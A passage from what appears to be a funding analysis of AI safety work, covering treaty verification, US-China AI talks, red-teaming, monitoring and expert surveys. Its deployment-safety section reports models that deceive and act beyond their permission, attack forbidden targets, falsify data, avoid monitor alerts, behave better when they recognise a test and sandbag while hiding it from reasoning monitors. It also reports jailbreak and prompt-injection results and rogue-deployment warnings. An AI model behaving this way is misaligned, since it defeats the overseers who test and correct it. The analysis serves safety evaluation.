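Inspectors would have to check what declared data centres are doing and find any that a country has hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so a country that cheats should have to defeat more than one.

One approach is to record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would tap the network cables and preserve evidence in a form that both sides could trust. Inspectors could later compare it with what the owner had declared. The design is still schematic, and it is not meant to find undeclared chips.

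Another approach is to measure electricity use. Training a model and answering users' questions may draw power in different patterns, so an inspector might detect a secret training run without reading confidential data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the idea with measurements from an Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. A related data set includes training hidden inside work that the operator declared as ordinary use. Moving from a test bench to a data centre with 100,000 chips and an owner who wants to cheat would be a big step.

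Secure mechanisms inside the chips could eventually replace some inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that resist a capable state trying to avoid detection, though weaker versions could be available in months. They knew of little progress in the year or so after that estimate, and they allow another one to two years to fit the mechanisms to existing chips. Until then, they think countries would have to gather their chips in places that inspectors can visit.

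The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* also predicts that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its outlook is more pessimistic for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, where detailed rules face severe political obstacles.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, gives a more optimistic view of timing. It argues that verification is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon, provided that the monitored countries cooperate to some extent. But it lists several projects that must start early, including data centres that both sides trust, chips that can run models but not train them, and better protection of model weights against theft. These projects are plausible targets for grants, because the tools may be years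 away if governments wait until they want an agreement.

### The political position in late 2026

In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation on AI followed. Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a dialogue between their governments in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

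During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe an exchange of views about risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would require using it.

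On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported a speech in which Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. The report does not mention whether the November round had taken place.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* suggests that limited bureaucratic capacity may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. A modest grant for technical advisers or joint exercises might therefore help, if both governments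 would accept it.

Limits on training are a much more distant prospect. Trump said before the summit that he opposed new rules that might slow AI development, though he added that the authorities could intervene when necessary. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Both governments seem to want a hotline, but they have shown little sign of wanting anything like MIRI's draft.

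Some people in the AI industry want more restraint. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies appealed to the US government in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Such statements make it harder for politicians to claim that only outsiders want restraint, but a company that supports a slower pace in principle may still oppose a treaty that would stop its next training run.

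### Evasion, concentrated power, lost benefits and backlash

The most obvious objection is that countries would cheat. Very large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power consumption, but smaller ones are easier to hide, and monitoring devices help only with chips that inspectors know about. Scher and colleagues propose searching for the rest through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. This might work against a project that needs tens of thousands of chips, but it seems less likely to work as training becomes more efficient. If a country openly leaves the agreement, detection doesn't help, and the outcome depends on whether the other countries are willing to enforce it.

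An agreement could also concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would hold vetoes over the world's most advanced AI research, and states would track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse this, but they think the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their reply depends on superintelligence being a realistic prospect, and someone who doubts that has little reason to accept the new surveillance powers.

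Slower AI could also slow medical progress. Dickens replies that a few decades of delay matter little compared with extinction if future generations count about as much as present ones. Many governments would reject that premise, but the comparison can also be made by counting only people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year halt prevented AI from averting 5% of those deaths, 30 million more people would die. If the halt also cut the risk of all 8 billion people being killed by 75 basis points, it would save 60 million lives in expectation. The lives lost and saved would be equal if AI could have averted 10% of deaths. MIRI's draft would reduce the loss by allowing existing models and specialised medical systems.

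The last objection concerns the funders. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects employees of AI companies to put large sums into American politics as their companies go public. He fears that the money will flow through a few organisations with similar tactics, provoking opponents and discouraging politicians from discussing AI at all. High-profile industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid the subject. Leicht also cites a safety group that ran advertisements against a congresswoman who had co-written a bill combining safety measures with limits on state AI laws. He argues that such attacks could deter politicians from proposing compromises.

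Dickens considers the risk of backlash real but worth taking, since policies rarely pass unless someone advocates for them. His review of protests found that peaceful ones increased public support, and he infers that advocacy milder than protest is unlikely to do harm. That inference is weak for a large foundation, because the public may see a wealthy donor's campaign very differently from a peaceful march. Leicht proposes supporting a wider range of organisations, including ones that can work with both parties.

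### What $10 million of preparation buys

Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on verification research, drafting and expert talks. In the table below, the work succeeds if workable terms and ways to verify compliance are ready when governments want them. Adoption means states ratify an agreement based on this work and comply with it. The values are illustrative, and the last column changes one factor at a time.

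| Factor | Value | Basis points left | Plausible range | Final result across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 500 basis points that the work touches | 50% | 250 | 36–80% | 0.10–0.22 |
| Fraction of that share removed if the work succeeds | 30% | 75 | 5–60% | 0.02–0.27 |
| Chance that the extra money tips the work into success | 2% | 1.5 | 0.5–5% | 0.03–0.34 |
| Chance that states adopt the result | 15% | 0.225 | 1–30% | 0.01–0.27 |
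| Chance that no one else would have paid | 60% | 0.135 | 30–80% | 0.07–0.18 |

The grant reduces the risk by an expected 0.135 basis points, at a cost of about $74 million per basis point. A 5% chance of a backlash that raises the risk by 1 basis point would cut the expected reduction to 0.085 basis points, almost the same as the interpretability grant's reduction after its own deduction for possible harm.

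The 50% is the 36 points for competition and spread plus 14 of the 22 points for failures inside the model. The 14 points are included because a slower race would give researchers more time to find hidden aims. The 30% is lower than the NPT's apparent effect in the five-state example. An AI agreement might be weaker, and a pause that ended after eight years would postpone some of the risk beyond the decade that the foundation counts. The 2% is based on the assumption that the preparation is equally likely to cost any amount up to $500 million.

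The chance of adoption has the widest range. The 15% comes from the earlier example with the frightening accident, but uses five conditions instead of six because the chance that the work succeeds already covers verification: 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.525⁵ = 0.15. Someone certain that no such accident would happen would put the chance of adoption at 4%. More money for engineers would not change this factor much, but advocacy or expert talks might.

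Nearly four-fifths of the 15% comes from the future with the accident, in which governments might have only months to act. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, so that the option exists later.

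Keeping a draft ready may be the best value of all this preparation. Suppose it costs $1 million over the decade and raises the chance of a working agreement in a crisis by half a percentage point. With a 20% chance of a crisis and 75 basis points at stake, the draft is worth 0.2 × 0.005 × 75 = 0.075 basis points, more than half of what the whole $10 million buys. Ten competing drafts would not be worth ten times as much. The draft would also be useless if the crisis drove the two countries further apart, or if its numbers were out of date. Most of the $1 million should therefore pay for revising the limits as training methods improve and for going through the text with the officials who would have to negotiate it.

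## Estimating what red-teaming and deployment safety buy

A safety test can change what a company does within weeks, even if there is no treaty and nobody understands how the model works internally. The test's value depends on whether the result changes a decision, and on how dangerous the model could still be after a good result.

### From capability tests to incident response

Deployment safety follows a rough sequence:

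| Stage | What testers or staff measure | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What the model can do, including with safeguards off | How strong the safeguards must be |
| Red-teaming | How much effort it takes to make the model cause harm | Which weaknesses to repair |
| Safeguards | How many harmful requests they block, and how many harmless ones | How strict to be, and with which users |
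| Release decision | The risk that remains | Whether to release, restrict, delay or shelve the model |
| Monitoring | How many harmful actions it catches, and how many false alarms it raises | Whether to stop a task or close an account |
| Incident response | The time taken to discover and contain a failure | Whether to shut a model down, warn victims or change the tests |

The order isn't strict. A failure after release should lead to new tests, and an alarming capability score can change how a developer handles a model that is still in training.

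### How a score becomes a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical, that require progressively stronger safeguards. A model reaches High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes four tests for this. One has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and experts' combined answers set the threshold at 80%.

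Astra scored 63%, but it declined to answer 16 of the questions fully. Counting those as correct raised its score to 90%. OpenAI makes this adjustment because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, so OpenAI treated it as High in biology.

In August 2026, early test results could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI then tightened controls on the model's development, including isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later confirmed the level, which means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The early test was useful because OpenAI acted on it before any customer had the model.

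### How much effort safeguards withstand

One of the clearest measures of a safeguard is how long skilled attackers need to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing. According to UKTN (2025), the time the Institute's experts needed to find a general-purpose ("universal") jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Every system tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies.

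At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour for an expert's time, a jailbreak that takes ten minutes costs about $33, and one that takes 40 times as long costs about $1,300. The higher price would discourage a casual user, but a criminal group could easily pay it. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work until the developer fixes the weakness.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once, so the success rate over many attempts is more informative. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran 1,810 attacks that used instructions hidden in material such as web pages to try to take over an agent. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra, down from 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

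Stricter safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra might slow or stop users trying to defend their own systems. It therefore applies a more cautious standard to accounts it considers higher risk, which limits the disruption to everyone else.

### Two release decisions

OpenAI restricted one model, Astra, and shelved another in September 2026 after testing them. At first, it gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

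The shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that it was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did tasks it didn't have permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had not quite met the company's standard for staying within scope and telling users what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways, including giving up less often on hard tasks.

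OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the stronger evidence that tests matter, because the company gave up a planned launch of a model that was better in some respects. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. OpenAI also made both decisions after the Hugging Face attack, while it was under unusual scrutiny. A company with less cautious management, or one closer to bankruptcy, might have released both models despite the same test results.

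OpenAI ran the internal tests itself, so an outside funder can't count their benefits as the likely result of a grant. Still, the decisions suggest that a developer will sometimes act on a bad test result. The adoption factor in the funder's estimate is the chance of that happening.

### Monitoring and incident response

Monitoring catches some problems that tests miss. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, for customers or inside the company, and its monitoring system can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

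Very rare failures are hard to monitor because false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 100 of 10 million tasks are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Paying people to investigate alarms, or improving how the system ranks them, may then prevent more harm than raising the share of dangerous tasks caught from 90% to 95%.

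OpenAI's tests include an example of this problem. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage company systems and hide it, a sensitive monitor with access to everything the model did caught nearly all the successful sabotage. But the production system also has to decide which alerts are urgent enough to page the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided a top-priority alert.

Delay can do just as much harm. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it occurred, then paused new training for two weeks to improve its monitoring and isolate its tests. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had the defence it needed but had not applied it to the agents involved. A funder could improve safety a lot by paying someone to look for such gaps, as long as the developer gave them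 access.

### What a clean result leaves open

OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs could reveal abilities that its tests missed. Tests of behaviour can also miss what a model is capable of doing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model an extremely difficult hacking task and a tempting but forbidden target outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

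The UK AI Security Institute then tried a different simulation, with difficult tasks and internet access that seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. The outside test therefore revealed a danger that OpenAI's similar test had missed, and an easy way to reduce the rate of attacks by about 97%.

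Even many test runs without a failure leave some uncertainty about how often a model fails. If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Astra falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, but never in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. The true rate with that explanation could still be as high as 3 ÷ 20,000, or 0.015%, which would mean 1,500 failures in 10 million tasks. Applying this limit to real use also assumes that real use resembles the test.

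### Models that recognise a test

That assumption becomes less plausible when a model can tell a test from real use. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of being tested. At a high effort setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's good behaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment.

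A new model could seem safer than the last one merely because it recognises more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks but only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 0.55% of runs, a little over half the true rate. If it recognises 90%, they will see it in 0.19%, less than a fifth of the true rate.

OpenAI tried to check whether test awareness explained Astra's improvement over the older GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned a test. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out,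 because a model's internal computations can contain signs of test recognition that never appear in its written reasoning, as the blackmail experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the Institute's hacking exercise was a simulation, which it was. If Astra attacks only simulated targets, the 12% figure overstates the danger. However, the Institute notes that models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their instructions, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated does little to protect real ones.

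### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitors can catch a harmful plan early by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before or between actions. OpenAI says this monitoring became less reliable with Astra, which writes shorter reasoning and more often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Testers gave the models problems with arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can follow such rules might be able to keep a harmful intention out of its reasoning.

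In a more worrying test, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model did this without instructions and the monitor missed it, the developer could underestimate the model's capabilities and choose weaker safeguards.

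The UK AI Security Institute estimates that, with no written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

The results are somewhat reassuring. Most of the evasion occurred when OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did much better, and caught every attack on the forbidden target in the hacking test. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long chains of reasoning inside innocent text. But OpenAI justified releasing a model that is harder to monitor partly by citing its better behaviour in alignment tests, and those tests are harder to trust when a model detects that it is being tested.

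Part of the dispute is about Astra's architecture, which reuses some layers in a loop. OpenAI is confident that this design did not cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried more that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitoring reasoning.

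OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes instead that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. One candidate is monitoring a model's activations, so interpretability grants become more valuable if the chain of thought keeps getting less informative.

### Tests that cause harm

Better isolation could prevent another escape like the Hugging Face attack, but a test can also create danger when the model succeeds at it. During one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in real software, and OpenAI had to begin reporting them to the software's maintainers.

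Isolating a test can make it less realistic. The UK AI Security Institute made its hacking exercise safe by having other language models simulate every response from the outside world, but Astra sometimes detected the inaccuracies. A grant for safer testing may therefore also need to cover the engineering that makes the simulation convincing.

Outside evaluators can be targets too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. As evaluators gain access to unreleased models, they will have to spend more of their budgets on security.

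### Who should pay

Developers have good reasons to pay for most of this work. Companies won't buy agents that leak their data, and a serious accident can interrupt training or delay a launch. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use, which it says takes a significant amount of computing power.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by red-teaming, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors favour outside scrutiny. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September also calls for an external auditor, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

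A grant for tests that a developer would otherwise have bought mainly saves the developer money. If there is a 70% chance that the developer would have paid for the same work, a $10 million grant buys only $3 million of additional testing in expectation, and the developer can spend what it saves on making its models more capable.

The argument for funding tests with outside money is that developers have a stake in the results and choose which tests to run, when to stop and what to publish. The Institute's hacking exercise gave a worse result than OpenAI's own, and outsiders have repeatedly found faults in developers' monitoring. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another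 safety nonprofit, also found new weaknesses.

The companies cooperated with these exercises, however, and it is hard to tell how much of the work they would otherwise have paid a commercial security firm to do. Such a firm would probably find many of the same faults but have less freedom to publish them.

Independence also depends on where the money comes from. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses free access and computing credit from the companies it assesses. elizabethbarnes of METR explains on the Effective Altruism Forum that it still needs to pay well because it competes with those companies for staff. Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that much of the expected growth in philanthropy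 depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. A scandal that lowered the companies' value could therefore reduce the money available to investigate them. Paying several years of a grant in advance would give an evaluator some protection.

Funding evaluators does not guarantee them enough access to models. Apollo had three days to test Astra, only two of them with high-volume access to its reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute ran out of time to test whether the model could evade monitors while working as an agent. Anthropic has committed to accepting the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedding evaluators could solve the access problem, but they would be less independent if the developer paid them or controlled what they published. An outside funder could pay their salaries on condition that they are free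 to publish unfavourable findings.

Even good access doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. METR published this warning before the Hugging Face attack in July, but it did not prevent the attack.

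The displacement argument is convincing for routine tests at rich companies, where a law or a customer will usually make the developer pay. It is weaker for investigations after an incident, attempts to defeat a developer's monitoring, and repeats of tests that produced a convenient result. But funding for this work is also growing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With Redwood's grant, the total is $107 million, which is more than the $100 million the funder has to divide.

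### The next $10 million

Suppose the foundation spends $10 million on an independent team that tests safeguards and monitoring at the main developers and has a secure facility for dangerous exercises. The work succeeds if the team finds a serious weakness that a developer's own staff would have missed, early enough for the developer to fix it. The values are illustrative, and the last column changes one factor at a time.

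| Factor | Value | Basis points left | Plausible range | Final result across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 500 basis points that the work touches | 50% | 250 | 35–70% | 0.11–0.21 |
| Fraction of that share removed if the work succeeds | 1% | 2.5 | 0.2–5% | 0.03–0.75 |
| Chance that the extra money tips the work into success | 40% | 1 | 15–70% | 0.06–0.26 |
| Chance that developers adopt the result | 60% | 0.6 | 30–90% | 0.08–0.23 |
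| Chance that no one else would have paid | 25% | 0.15 | 10–60% | 0.06–0.36 |

The grant reduces the risk by an expected 0.15 basis points, at about $67 million per basis point. A 1% chance that a test escapes its facility or gives false reassurance, raising the risk by 5 basis points, would lower the expected reduction to 0.1 basis points.

The 50% consists of 35 of the 42 points for misuse and accidents, 11 of the 22 for failures inside the model, and 4 of the 36 for competition and spread. The other 7 points for misuse and accidents are for open-weight models, which nobody can monitor after release. Half of the points for failures inside the model count because monitoring can stop a harmful action even if it doesn't reveal the hidden aim behind it.

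A repair usually removes only a small fraction of the risk because it protects one company for a limited time. Suppose that company accounts for 20% of the relevant risk over ten years, the repair removes a quarter of that share, and new models make it obsolete after two years. The repair then removes 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1% of the total. If five equally risky companies had the same weakness and all repaired it, the fraction would be 5%. Funding test methods that other developers can reuse could therefore achieve more than another audit of a single model.

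The 40% chance of success is much higher than the 2% for interpretability or international agreements because small teams have already found weaknesses at two developers in three weeks. The estimate is no higher than 40% because many vulnerabilities are minor, and the developer might have found the serious ones itself.

The foundation has most control over the last factor, the chance that no one else would pay for the work. If choosing work that developers, governments and other donors were neglecting raised that chance from 25% to 50%, the grant's expected reduction would double to 0.3 basis points. The foundation might find such work at companies that do little testing of their own, but if those companies were half as likely to repair what the team found, the expected reduction would fall back to 0.15 basis points.

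## Using expert judgment without being misled by it

The estimates for the three hypothetical grants were 0.1 basis points for interpretability, 0.135 for international agreements and 0.15 for deployment safety. Changing almost any factor within its plausible range could change their order, so a funder will want to know what specialists think. But a specialist's answer is useful only for the question the specialist was answering, which is often narrower than the funder's.

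### The 2025 survey

The most detailed ranking comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. About 10% (53 people) responded between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated areas from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements. For importance, the statement was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, with the threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion mentioned earlier. For tractability, it was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score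 out of 25. These areas scored highest, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, persuade or recognise their situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
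| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Experts rated some kinds of deployment safety work higher than others. Six of the top ten areas concern better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank, continuous monitoring and incident response came 33rd and defences against jailbreaks came 51st.

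Interpretability is even more scattered:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Mechanisms and limits of models' reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 27 | Changing early training to make models easier to interpret | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 15.20 |
| 39 | Eliciting knowledge that a model has but doesn't reveal | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
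| 50 | How a model's internals develop during training | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 12.32 |
| 55 | Foundations of interpretability | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

The gap between 13th and 60th place is consistent with the experiments in which sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple probes. Raters largely agreed that validating the methods was worthwhile, but they disagreed widely about features and circuits. The published average and variance for that area's importance are possible only if at least one of the seven raters gave it a 5 and at least one gave it a 1.

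O'Brien and colleagues also list nine areas that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. Most are security problems, such as controlling access to models, but they also include the mechanisms of reasoning and eliciting hidden knowledge. For these areas, O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes lasting several years. They also include the mechanisms of reasoning among their 15 most promising areas, although its tractability score of 3.5 is below their stated cut-off of 4.

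### Why the ranking can't settle the choice

Four of the top five areas had only three or four raters on each question. If one more person had given the leading area a 3 for importance, its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score to 19.1, putting it joint fourth. The raters may also have favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers in the listed areas, and because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how many rated their own specialism.

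The survey also deliberately left out governance, so it did not rank international agreements. The closest area is probably monitoring and verification built into hardware, which came 49th amid strong disagreement. That ranking is some evidence about the engineering, but not about whether a treaty would work. Most of the respondents who described their background were computer scientists or machine learning researchers, and only 7% gave policy or governance as their main field.

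The third problem is the definition of tractability. Its $10 million figure happens to match the funder's blocks, but its two-year limit puts slow research at a disadvantage. A method that needs six years to mature will score badly even if funding its first two years is an excellent use of money.

Suppose O'Brien and colleagues had asked about $100 million over ten years instead. The new tractability ratings below are invented for illustration, while the other figures come from the survey.

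| Research area | Importance | Tractability, two years | Promise | Tractability, ten years | New promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.7 | 4.4 | 20.5 |
| Mechanisms and limits of reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Validating interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 | 4.3 | 18.8 |
| Eliciting hidden knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
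| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 |

Research on the mechanisms of reasoning now comes first. A tractability rating of just 3.94 would be enough for it to match the 19.7 that agent oversight scored in the real survey. Feature and circuit analysis couldn't reach 19.7 under any definition of tractability, because even a perfect 5 would give it only 17.1. A funder who wants to back feature and circuit analysis has to argue that the raters underestimated its importance.

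Even a much larger survey of this kind wouldn't produce estimates in basis points. The highest-scoring area scored 4.6 times as high as the lowest, but the true difference in risk removed per dollar could easily be a hundredfold. The importance question also assumed that somebody would use the solutions, and no question covered whether another funder would have paid for the work anyway. The survey is therefore better evidence about the chance that extra money leads to progress than about the other factors in the estimates.

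### Wider questions and unranked lists

Answers were very different when respondents could choose policy work. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential-risk work answered questions about where the field should put more resources. Asked to pick up to three of 14 areas, they most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth.

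This doesn't contradict the technical survey, since one group compared research areas and the other compared research with politics. But the summit's organisers had selected people who already worried about existential risk, and some respondents had read the same memos on what to prioritise before they answered. Respondents who expected AI that could do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while the rest leaned towards spending less. The answers predate the Hugging Face attack and are now mostly of historical interest.

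The Singapore Consensus avoids these problems by listing technical priorities without ranking them. That probably made it easier for the participants to agree, but it doesn't help a funder who can't afford everything on the list. It works better as a checklist for finding gaps. Such gaps are common. Respondents to the 2025 survey suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the 105.

A funder can often learn more by asking specialists about one factor at a time. Engineers who run monitoring systems could estimate how often a developer repairs the faults that outsiders find, and former negotiators could estimate the chance that states adopt a draft. They should write down their numbers and reasons before discussing them, much as the MIT panel did. Otherwise, the group may just repeat one confident person's estimate.

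### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a method called the S-process, which lets experts disagree without forcing them to vote or compromise. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) describes a round with six recommenders and three funders. The process works roughly like this:

1. Recommenders look through the applications, declare conflicts of interest and investigate some applications more closely. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about an organisation but can't fund it.
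2. For each application they evaluate, they draw a marginal value curve, which shows how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding.
3. They discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value giving each one more money to direct.
5. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns. Each gives the next sum to whichever project has the highest remaining value on their own curve, given what it has already received.
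6. Funders examine the results, adjust their curves if they wish and settle the final grants.

To see how this differs from averaging, suppose two recommenders have $1 million each and three projects need $1 million each. The values are invented.

| Project | Technical recommender | Policy recommender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Draft agreement | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
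| Safeguard testing | 6 | 6 | 6 |

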